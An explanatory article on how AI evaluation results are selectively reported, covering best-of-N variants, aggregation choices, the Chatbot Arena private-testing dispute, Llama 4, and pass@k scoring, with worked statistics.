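# Selective reporting of AI evaluation results: best runs, quartiles and pooled figures

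## How raw results become a headline figure

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how safely it behaves, under stated conditions. Developers run evaluations during training and before release, and universities, government institutes and independent testers run their own. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Companies choose models based on the results, which policymakers also cite.

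Most people see only an evaluation's headline figure, the single number people use to announce or remember it, such as "88% on a test of general knowledge". Summarising many results in one number can make a model look more capable or safer than it is, even if none of the results is false. Selective reporting, which need not be deliberate, means publishing some results or summaries because they are favourable and leaving out others that were available.

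### What an evaluation produces

An item is one question or task in a test. Each try at an item is an attempt, and some tests allow several. A run is one complete pass through the test, or one complete trial of a long task. Two runs of the same model often give different results, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers may also train or tune several versions of a model, called variants, before release. Every run has test conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools the model has, and the time limit.

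The raw outcome is a large table. Suppose a developer has three variants, tries two prompts, and runs each combination eight times on a test of 500 items. The table holds 3 × 2 × 8 × 500 = 24,000 scores, and the announcement will contain one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, points out that every benchmark run already generates the test conditions, the items, the model's responses and a score for each response, and that evaluators routinely discard these records once they have the total.

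### Selecting, scoring and aggregating

The path from table to number has a standard form. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, write the evaluation of a model *m* on a benchmark *Q* as

EVALUATE(*m*, *Q*) = AGGREGATE of SCORE(*m*, *q*), over all items *q* in SELECT(*Q*)

SELECT picks the items that count, SCORE turns the model's answer on each item into a number, and AGGREGATE combines those numbers into a single figure. The simplest case is ordinary accuracy, which uses every item, scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, and averages the scores.

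An evaluator can have good reasons not to use the simplest case. Hofmann's group replaced two of the three parts. Their method estimates an ability θ for each model by assuming that its chance of answering item *j* correctly is logistic(*a*(θ − *b*)), an S-shaped curve in which *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. It then gives each model the items that are most informative at its level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, this gave steadier scores than a random sample of items and better predicted a model's rank on a related test, with fifty times fewer items. A departure from plain accuracy is therefore not evidence of trickery, though it does mean that somebody chose one method when others were available.

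Developers can choose which whole benchmarks to report, as well as which items. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan examined several AI announcements. OpenAI's post on GPT-4o covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic, a rival developer, had used for Claude 3 a few months before. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the missing four, but he had no way to know.

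Scoring looks more mechanical, although someone must still decide how to score a refusal or a garbled reply. SCORE also depends on the prompt and on which run supplied the answers, but the formula shows neither. According to Chan, OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, using a prompt that had the model reason step by step. GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the method used for the other models. Its lead over Claude 3 Opus, for which Anthropic had published a score of 86.8%, is 1.9 points with the first method and 0.4 with the second. OpenAI's caption disclosed the step-by-step prompt but made it less clear that the competitors' scores were obtained without it.

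Aggregation can change a study's conclusion. Chan gives the example of an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helps people design biological weapons. OpenAI split the job into five parts, such as acquiring materials and preparing the agent for release. Access to GPT-4 improved experts' performance on all five parts and students' performance on three. OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests, made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter to compensate, and reported no significant effect. Chan objects that the five parts belong to one task, and that adding them together gives a significant effect for people with some expertise. A stricter threshold is a normal guard against false positives when running many tests, so OpenAI's choice is defensible taken alone. But on Chan's account, whether the effect is significant depends on whether the parts are tested separately or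 together, a choice most readers of the headline would never hear about.

### Eight runs, six summaries

A small invented example makes the choices at the last step easier to see. One model takes one test eight times under the same conditions and scores, in ascending order:

48, 52, 55, 57, 59, 62, 70, 77

The mean is the sum of the results divided by the number of results. The median is the middle of the sorted results, or halfway between the middle two if the number of results is even. Quartiles are the three cut points that divide the sorted results into four equal groups. People also call the groups themselves quartiles, and here each contains two runs.

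| Summary | Value | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 480 ÷ 8 | What does a run score on average? |
| Median | 58 | halfway between 57 and 59 | What score do half the runs beat? |
| Interquartile mean | 58.25 | average of 55, 57, 59 and 62 | How does the model do once the unusual runs are set aside? |
| Top-quartile mean | 73.5 | average of 70 and 77 | How does it do when things go well? |
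| Best run | 77 | the highest score | What has it managed at least once? |
| Bottom-quartile mean | 50 | average of 48 and 52 | How does it do when things go badly? |

All six are correct. They run from 50 to 77 and come from the same eight numbers.

The right figure depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who will use the model once should look at the mean or the median. Someone who can run it eight times, and can tell which result is best, can reasonably use the 77. A tester who worries about what a dangerous model might do at its best also has reason to look at the highest scores. A figure can mislead readers who need a different one. Suppose a rival model takes the same test eight times and scores between 64 and 66 each time, with a mean of 65. The first model ranks higher by best run, 77 to 66, but lower by mean, 60 to 65.

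The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their mean. It is calculated by squaring each distance, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of results, and taking the square root. For the eight runs it is about 9.5 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true long-run average in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. For these runs it goes from 52 to 68, on the usual assumptions that the runs are independent and their spread is roughly bell-shaped. The best run, at 77, lies well outside this range because the interval concerns the average, while 77 is a single result picked for being high. A ninth run would more likely score near 60, and the gap of about 17 points is the selection effect.

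### Summary, selection and fabrication

Suppose a model's scores over eight runs have a mean of 60 and a maximum of 77. A report can legitimately give either figure if it also states the number of runs and whether the figure is the mean or the best. Reporting only that "the model scores 77" is undisclosed selection, because readers will take a real result from the best run for the model's typical score. Reporting a score of 81 would be fabrication, since no run produced it.

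HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the US health department's rules for the research it funds, define fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification covers changing or omitting results "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research record." Leaving out results can therefore be misconduct, but the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

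Those rules don't govern an AI company's product launch, but they show what an accusation of misconduct would have to establish. Undisclosed selection of AI results will often fall short of that standard, because disclosure norms are still too loose for a "significant departure" from them to be easy to show, and because intent is frequently missing.

Outright fabrication of results seems to be uncommon. Chan, whose essay is critical of the companies, calls fraud rare and writes that "specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct." He objects to the general claims that companies base on them.

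### Why selection needs no intent

The statistics paper *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how honest researchers end up selecting results. It starts from four ways to analyse data. A researcher can apply the only test there is. She can choose one of several possible tests before seeing the data. She can run a single test chosen after seeing the data, when different data would have led her to choose another. Or she can run many tests and report the best, which is called fishing.

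In Gelman and Loken's notation, *y* is the data and φ stands for all the analyst's choices, such as what to exclude and what to compare. A researcher who fishes runs many analyses and reports the best result, T(*y*; φ_best(*y*)). A researcher who runs a single test, but settles on it after seeing the data, reports T(*y*; φ(*y*)), where the choices still depend on the data. Gelman and Loken think researchers mostly do the second. Critics who accuse them of fishing are then mistaken, and the researchers, knowing they ran only one analysis, conclude that they have no problem.

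An analyst notices that two of the eight runs scored low, at 48 and 52, opens their logs, and finds that a software tool crashed during both. Dropping broken runs is sensible, so she drops them, and the mean of the remaining six is 63.3. The tool also crashed during the run that scored 77, but nobody opened that log because the score looked fine. Dropping all three broken runs gives a mean of 60.6. She did only one analysis and used a defensible rule, but her mean was still almost three points higher because she checked for faults only in the runs with disappointing scores.

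In psychology, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn used simulations and two real experiments in *False-positive psychology* (2011) to show that flexible collection, analysis and reporting of data greatly raise the rate of false findings. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping variables, conditions or participants to get a significant result. They wrote that everyone knew this was wrong, but only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk," and that their simulations persuaded them it was closer to robbing a bank.

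Applying this to AI calls for some caution, because Gelman and Loken were writing about significance tests on small, noisy samples. They say the problem shrinks when real differences are large and measurements are good. A model that beats another by thirty points on a long test is probably better at that test, however the analyst handled a couple of broken runs, but a one-point lead could depend on that choice.

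AI research does add one aggravating factor, which is that another try costs almost nothing. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the choices open to researchers who study AI agents as if they were human subjects. Several of them concern reporting:

- running different numbers of samples and reporting selectively among them
- deciding how to average over runs or items after seeing the results
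- trying many metrics and reporting the best one
- removing runs by a rule made up afterwards
- reporting only the models, prompts or conditions that fit the hypothesis
- leaving out pilot studies, or presenting exploratory work as if it had been the plan

To show the effect, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Nine models, three framings of the instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of delivering it, five questions and two rules for outliers make 2,430 defensible combinations. The results ranged from reverse anchoring, through no anchoring, to effects stronger than people typically show, and a researcher could have justified publishing any of these conclusions. Vaccaro offers this only as an illustration, and notes that ordinary benchmarks leave less room for such choices because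 their items are fixed and their metrics are standard. They still leave some, as GPT-4o's two MMLU scores show.

### Testing a headline

Condensing results into a headline figure is harmless if a reader who saw all the results would draw the same conclusion, and misleading otherwise. Whether a figure is misleading therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. A reader who saw all eight runs would still agree that the model can reach the high seventies, but wouldn't agree that it beats its rival, at least if they care about average performance.

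When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, it described the model as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and compared it with GPT-4, reporting 84.9% against 67% on one coding test. The GPT-4 scores dated from that model's launch in March 2023, and OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. A reader who had seen those scores would have been much less impressed. Chan still did not consider Anthropic's choice unreasonable, because the launch scores were OpenAI's own and Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that others had reported higher ones. He also believed, from using the models, that Opus was slightly better.

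Applying the test requires all the results, and outsiders seldom have them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources, each with a claim that a model shrunk to run more cheaply performs as well as the original. None of the 16 had released the item-by-item outputs needed to check its claim, though three had released such outputs for other tests. File size can't be the obstacle, since the outputs for a benchmark of a few thousand items take up only a few megabytes. Bigger collections are feasible too. The project behind *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* has gathered more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

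Without the underlying results, researchers can still look for signs of selection in the published scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried this by estimating models' general capability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers publicly report and once from benchmarks that they don't. If developers were tuning for the tests they publish, or publishing only flattering scores, models should look stronger on the first set. The comparison found no statistically significant evidence of this, which counts against the idea that selective reporting badly distorts the overall ranking of models. But the comparison was coarse, because a benchmark went into the first set for every developer if just one had publicly reported it. It could also easily miss an effect of a point or two on one test, which is often the whole margin in a launch announcement.

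## Reporting the best of several model versions or runs

How many points a developer gains by reporting its best result depends on how many results it could choose from and how much they varied. These two factors explain most of the largest public dispute over selective reporting in AI, which was about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

### How far the best lies above the average

Suppose a developer has N variants or runs whose scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The best of them will on average score

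E[best of N] = μ + *c*_N × *s*

Here *c*_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one draw falls below *x*, the chance that all N do is Φ(*x*)^N. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the highest draw, N φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(N−1), where φ is the density of a single draw. *c*_N is the average of *x* under the density of the highest draw. For two draws, it is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

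| Results to choose from (N) | *c*_N | Expected gain if *s* is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 |

The first few extra tries raise the expected best result the most. Going from one try to ten adds about one and a half standard deviations, while going from ten to fifty adds less than half that. The eight invented runs in the previous section had a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the formula predicts a best run 13.5 points above the mean. The actual best was 17 points above, which is a little lucky even for the best of eight.

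Real variants usually start from the same base model and answer the same questions, so their scores are seldom independent and tend to be high or low together. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, a fraction *r* of the variance is common to all the variants and the remaining 1 − *r* is particular to each. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so it adds nothing to the gain from picking the best one. The expected gain falls to *c*_N × *s* × √(1 − *r*), which is half as large when the correlation is 0.75 as when the scores are independent.

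### How much survives a retest

Variants differ in score partly because some are better than others and partly because some had better luck with the questions, the sampling of words or the people judging them. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the real differences and *e* that of the measurement noise. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the scores is *s*² = *t*² + *e*².

With ten variants, *t* = 5 and *e* = 10, *s* is about 11.2, and the winner should lead the average variant by 1.54 × 11.2, or about 17 points. Only a share *t*²/(*t*² + *e*²) of that lead reflects real quality, which here is 25/125, or one fifth. If the developer tests the winner again on fresh questions, it should lead by about 3.4 points. The other 13.8 points are the selection effect. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean, and it happens even when nobody has done anything wrong.

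If *t* = 10 and *e* = 5 instead, the winner's observed lead is still about 17 points, but it keeps 13.8 of them when it is retested and loses 3.4. A reader can't tell from the winning score alone which case applies, but a developer can find out by choosing the winner on one set of results and reporting its score on another.

The right way to retest a score depends on whether the claim is about one trained program or the method used to train it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, training depends heavily on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the two average learning curves looked as though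 they came from different algorithms. If a researcher publishes the score from the best seed, testing that trained program again would confirm it. Training again with the same method and a new seed will usually give a lower score, so the best seed's advantage is noise if the claim is about the method.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and sets the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)). The site then converts β into points, and a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars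 of investment by these scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count the unreleased models that developers were testing on the leaderboard. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, whose own models compete there. Between January and March 2025 they used a script to collect 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all active in March, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, Amazon had 7, and six other companies had one or two each. Cohere had 4, which the researchers had submitted for their own experiments. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

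The count is probably about right, though asking a model "Who are you?" is an imperfect way to learn who built it. The number of replies supporting each identification ranges from one or two to dozens, and 14 other models remained unidentified. LMArena also did not publish the private scores, a bigger limitation. Singh and colleagues could therefore show that Meta had the opportunity to pick the best of 27 models, but they could not measure what it gained.

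They proved that choosing the best of several variants inflates a rating on average, without assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. If F(*x*) is the chance that one variant's estimated rating falls below *x*, the chance that all N do is F(*x*)^N. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the best rating is less likely to fall below any given level than a single variant's rating is. The best rating is therefore higher on average whenever the ratings vary at all. This matters for the leaderboard because the Bradley–Terry calculation treats each model's results as an unbiased sample.

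As a practical test, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers used only two copies to limit the demand on volunteers' time. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly stronger on different benchmarks. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

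The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. The 95% intervals extend roughly 21 points either side of each score, so the standard error is about 11 points for each score and about 15 for the difference between two scores. The 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error. The 38-point gap between the different versions is a little over two, so some of it is probably real, but it could easily be smaller on a retest.

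Singh and colleagues also simulated a larger search, but their paper reports the results inconsistently. In the summary of findings, 10 variants raise the best score by about 100 points, while in the detailed account, 20 variants raise it by about 50. More variants should never give a smaller gain, so these figures can't describe the same simulation. Under the normal formula, the first needs a standard deviation of about 65 and the second about 27. The researchers most likely revised the simulation and forgot to update the summary. Both figures come from simulations, so neither should be quoted as a measurement of what happened on Chatbot Arena.

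### What the two sides dispute

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operator estimated the boost from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. It called the 100-point figure an artefact of an arbitrarily chosen variance. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, which it said the researchers had left out although it had supplied them. The paper now prints the intervals. (LMArena gives the lower of the two scores as 1054, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

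A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate of 11 points. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of β after *n* votes is about 2/√*n*, which at 3,000 votes is 6.3 points on the leaderboard's scale. If all 50 variants are equally good, the expected boost is 2.25 times that (the value of *c*_N for 50 variants), or about 14 points. This is close enough to 11, given that the calculation ignores ties.

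LMArena says it used to announce models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes. With that many votes, the standard error is nearly 8 points. By the same reasoning, the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants, the number Meta tested, would be rated about 15 points too high. That is far less than 100 points, but similar to the gap that put four models between Cohere's identical copies.

New votes reduce this bias. If LMArena keeps the original votes and adds the same number of new ones, the bias halves, and with nine times as many new votes it falls to a tenth. The operator is therefore right that new votes correct the rating, but they don't change the figure in a company's launch announcement, where many people will have seen it.

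The two simulations partly measure different things. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in true skill, so the gain from picking the best one reflects both true skill (*t*) and random error (*e*). LMArena simulated copies of one model, so its gain comes only from *e*. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the leaderboard, argues that real differences between variants are not a problem, because a benchmark is partly meant to find the best model, and that the random part disappears with more data.

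This objection is right about the size of the selection effect. For picking the best of ten variants to add 100 points, the standard deviation between them must be about 65 points, of which only 6 to 11 can be noise at normal vote counts. Nearly all the variation would then be real, and so would nearly all of the winner's lead. A gain that large would mean the developer had found a much better model, at least as judged by Chatbot Arena's voters.

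But a real gain can still make a comparison between companies unfair. Suppose the true ratings of company A's variants average 1200 and those of company B's average 1210, with a standard deviation of 10 within each company. If A tests ten variants and submits the best, while B submits one without testing, A's model should reach about 1215 and finish above B's, although B generally makes better models. The ranking would be correct for the two submitted models but wrong for the companies, because B may have had an equally good variant that it never found.

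Access to testing therefore matters, and the two accounts of it conflict. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere itself test nine models in early 2025. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that support could vary with capacity. Both accounts could be largely true if the rule was open to everyone but only some developers realised how many variants they could test. LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional and to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording had not made this clear.

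The operator's defence also depends on the developer releasing the variant that won. If the developer releases a different one, people who download it don't benefit even from the real part of the winner's lead.

### The Llama 4 case

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, one of its models, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could download seemed worse than models ranked below it. The leaderboard listed a different version, which Meta had optimised for conversation. Meta's announcement called it an experimental chat version, but anyone who saw only the ranking would have assumed it was the released model. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, but this entry does not seem to fit that policy.

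Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the benchmarks' test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied this within days. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to software implementations that still needed fixing.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit." According to The Decoder's article on his account, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

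LeCun's statement doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial. A company can keep every test question out of its training data and still report one variant's score on a coding test and another's on a chat leaderboard. LeCun's account also calls for some caution, because he was leaving to found a rival company, he considers language models a dead end, and he has said that he had almost nothing to do with them at Meta after the first Llama. But he was a senior insider, and his description matches what outsiders had already found about Maverick.

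Combining the best scores of different variants can produce a large gain even if every score is exact. Consider three invented variants of one model:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Variant B | 70 | 72 | 65 | 69 |
| Variant C | 68 | 64 | 78 | 70 |
| Best in each column | 80 | 72 | 78 | 76.7 |

No variant averages more than 70, yet a company that reports the best score on each test, regardless of variant, can show an average of 76.7. Repeating the tests would not expose the problem, because each variant would get the same scores again. An outsider would need to ask for all three scores from a single variant to find it.

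Choosing the best variant separately for each benchmark raises the reported average more than choosing one variant for all of them. Suppose a developer has ten variants and nine benchmarks, and that scores vary between variants with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently on each benchmark. Averaging over nine benchmarks cuts the standard deviation to 1 point, so the variant with the best average should beat the typical one by about 1.5 points. Choosing a separate winner for each benchmark gains 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points, on each and therefore on the average too. With K benchmarks, choosing separate winners gains √K times as much as choosing a single one.

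### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so they can't subtract the selection effect. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being good evidence that the developer's model was better.

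The method starts by dividing the lead by its standard error to get *z*. With no hidden variants, a lead passes the usual one-sided 5% test if *z* is above about 1.64. Yang and Chen then assume the situation most favourable to a false claim, in which every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival and no better. If *k* variants had independent leads over the rival, the chance that at least one would reach *z* by luck is

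1 − Φ(*z*)^*k*

If the variants are independent and none has a real lead, the chance that at least one reaches *z* = 2.61 is below 0.5% with one variant, 4.9% with eleven and about 11.5% with twenty-seven. At a 5% threshold, a lead of that size therefore supports a claim after a search of eleven variants but not twenty-seven.

The leads aren't independent, however, because the variants resemble one another and all face the same rival. If any two leads have correlation *r*, the chance becomes the average of

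1 − Φ((*z* − √*r* × H) / √(1 − *r*))^*k*

over a standard normal variable H, which stands for the luck they have in common. The higher the correlation, the less another variant adds. On a fixed benchmark, two variants that answer every question identically get identical scores, and choosing between them gains nothing. (Chatbot Arena is different, since even identical copies meet different voters.) In the illustrative scenarios that Yang and Chen worked out, 27 related variants called for the same margin of safety as somewhere between 5 and 19 independent ones.

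Nobody outside the company knows how closely its variants resemble one another, so the result is a curve covering a range of assumed correlations. The horizontal axis shows the lowest correlation assumed between the scores of any two hidden variants, and the vertical axis shows the largest number of hidden variants for which the lead would still hold. If the curve passes through 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the claim holds for up to 17 hidden variants, provided the scores of every pair have a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve doesn't show how many variants the developer actually tried.

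The assumed correlation has to be the one between the scores that decide the ranking, which can differ greatly from how often the variants agree on individual questions. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying gives each benchmark equal weight, and GSM8K's average is much noisier because it has only 1,319 questions against MMLU's 14,042. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the random variation in the combined score, and the versions agreed far less on it, so the correlation between their combined scores was 0.46.

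Under the √(1 − *r*) rule, a correlation of 0.90 leaves 32% of the selection effect that independent variants would have, and 0.46 leaves 73%. Using 0.90 when 0.46 is correct would underestimate the effect by more than half. But the 0.46 figure assumes that each question is a separate random draw. When the analysis treated whole MMLU subjects as the random units, the correlation rose to 0.92.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that a model beat another developer's model ranked next to it. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support before any adjustment for hidden variants. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors.

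The three remaining claims differed in how many variants the developer could have tested before they lost their support. The weakest (*z* = 1.81) lost it at three variants. Another (*z* = 3.26) was still supported at 27 under the Bonferroni correction, a strict method that divides the 5% threshold by the number of tries and needs no assumption about correlation. The third, the claim of the top-ranked model (*z* = 2.61), was still supported at 13 to 17 variants under the correlations that Yang and Chen used as examples. At a correlation of 0.56, that number fell to 8 once they allowed for uncertainty in the other inputs. The claim would remain supported at 27 only if every pair of hidden variants correlated at 0.85 or more. In every family they measured on a comparable combined score, the lowest pairwise correlation was below 0.85.

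The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and nobody has shown that developers tested variants on that scale for the Open LLM Leaderboard. The audit also doesn't show that the 391 claims are false. Neighbours in a crowded ranking are the hardest models to tell apart, and a model fifty places above another may well be clearly better. For most neighbours, though, hidden variants hardly matter, because the gap is already within ordinary noise. They matter for leads of around two or three standard errors, which look convincing if the developer tested one model but may not be if it tested twenty. A lead on the leaderboard's second version, with *z* = 3.01, held up under every adjustment for 27 hidden variants in the main audit.

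All these calculations assume that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. The curve gives no guarantee when a team tests a variant, studies the score and trains the next one to improve on it.

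## Allowing several attempts at each task

A developer that reports the best of several variants or runs makes one selection for the whole test. It can also allow several attempts at each item and combine them into one score per item. The combined score can be far higher than the chance of success on a single attempt. Whether the higher score reflects a benefit to users depends mostly on how someone finds the successful attempt among the failures.

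### Ways to score several attempts

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of succeeding at an item each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The simplest score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is *p*. Two other scores use *k* attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance that at least one succeeds

pass^k = *p*^*k*, the chance that all of them succeed

For an item with *p* = 0.5, five attempts give a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

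A majority vote, which developers often label cons@k (for "consensus"), scores only the most common answer among the *k* attempts. If an item has just two possible answers and *k* is odd, the vote is right with probability

Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*k*−*j*), summed over every *j* greater than *k*/2

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* things from *k*. Five votes turn a 60% chance into 68%, but they also turn a 40% chance into 32%. With more possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong ones, a vote among 64 attempts will be right more than 95% of the time. Voting helps on items where the right answer is the model's most common one, and hurts where the model has a favourite mistake.

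The developer can also have a second program, called a scoring model, rate the *k* answers, and then submit the highest-rated one. The probability that this best-of-k method succeeds is pass@k multiplied by the chance that the scoring model picks a right answer when there is one. The probability is therefore pass@k with a perfect scoring model, pass@1 with one that picks at random, and lower than pass@1 with one that tends to rate confident wrong answers above right ones.

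Each of these scores is an average over the items in a test, and the average success rate alone isn't enough to calculate pass@k or pass^k. A model that always solves half the items and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model with an even chance of solving each item. The first model's pass@5 and pass^5 are also 50%, while the second's are 97% and 3%.

### Three successes in ten attempts

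An evaluator doesn't know *p*, only that *c* of *n* attempts succeeded. The obvious approach is to put *c*/*n* into the formulas above, but on average that gives too low a figure for pass@k and too high a figure for pass^k. The estimates of *p* scatter around the true value, and because the formulas are curved, errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The unbiased estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

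pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Both formulas treat each possible group of *k* attempts from the *n* as a separate experiment. The first finds the share of groups with no success and subtracts it from 1. The second finds the share of groups with only successes. Both work only if *n* is at least *k*.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports tests of an Anthropic model on a simulated corporate network. The exercise has 32 steps and would take a person 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. The exercise counts as solved if one success in ten attempts is enough, but the success rate per attempt is 30%.

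There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from the ten. In 35 of them all three attempts failed, so pass@3 is 85/120, or 71%. Only one consists of the three successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%. Putting the 30% success rate into the simple formulas would give 66% for pass@3 and 2.7% for pass^3.

| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | How likely is one attempt to finish? |
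| pass@3 | 71% | How likely is at least one of three attempts to finish? |
| pass^3 | 0.8% | How likely are three attempts all to finish? |
| Any success in ten | Yes | Can the model finish at all? |
| Average steps completed | 22 of 32 | How far does an attempt get on average? |

Pass@3 is more relevant than pass@1 for someone worried about a patient attacker, because an attacker can often try again. (Repeated attacks on a model's own safeguards raise the same issue.) But the model would be nearly useless at this task for anyone who needed it to finish every time.

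The average number of steps gives some indication of how far the unsuccessful attempts got, which the success rate leaves out. If three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18. That is only slightly further than the older Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, which averaged 16 across all its attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from roughly 11% to 60%, using the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples. Pass@3 would be 29% if the true rate were at the bottom of that range and 94% if it were at the top. The figures also depend on how long each attempt can run. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and the model was still improving at that limit. The institute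 also warned that the simulation had no active defenders, so a 30% success rate there is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes its results as 6 of 10 on the same exercise and 3 of 10 on a second one that no model had finished before. On the first exercise, 6 of 10 gives a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 17%. The success rate doubled, but its interval, roughly 31% to 83%, overlaps heavily with the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour would appear about 18% of the time. The success on the second exercise makes a real improvement more likely. The institute's chart marks the best attempts with separate dashed lines, according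 to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so they are hard to mistake for typical ones.

### When several attempts are part of the product

A company can fairly include several attempts at each task in its product if an automatic checker can identify a success and the company states the cost. For example, a programmer with a good set of tests can ask for ten programs and keep one that passes. Anyone who pays for another ten attempts and uses the same checker can expect the same success rate, so the gain is real, unlike the gain from picking a lucky variant.

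Without a checker, pass@k can be nearly meaningless. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing has a pass@4 of 68%, and 32 guesses almost always include the right answer. This doesn't help users, who would already need to know the answer to pick out the right guess. If a developer uses the answer key to pick, it reports a level of performance that users can't get.

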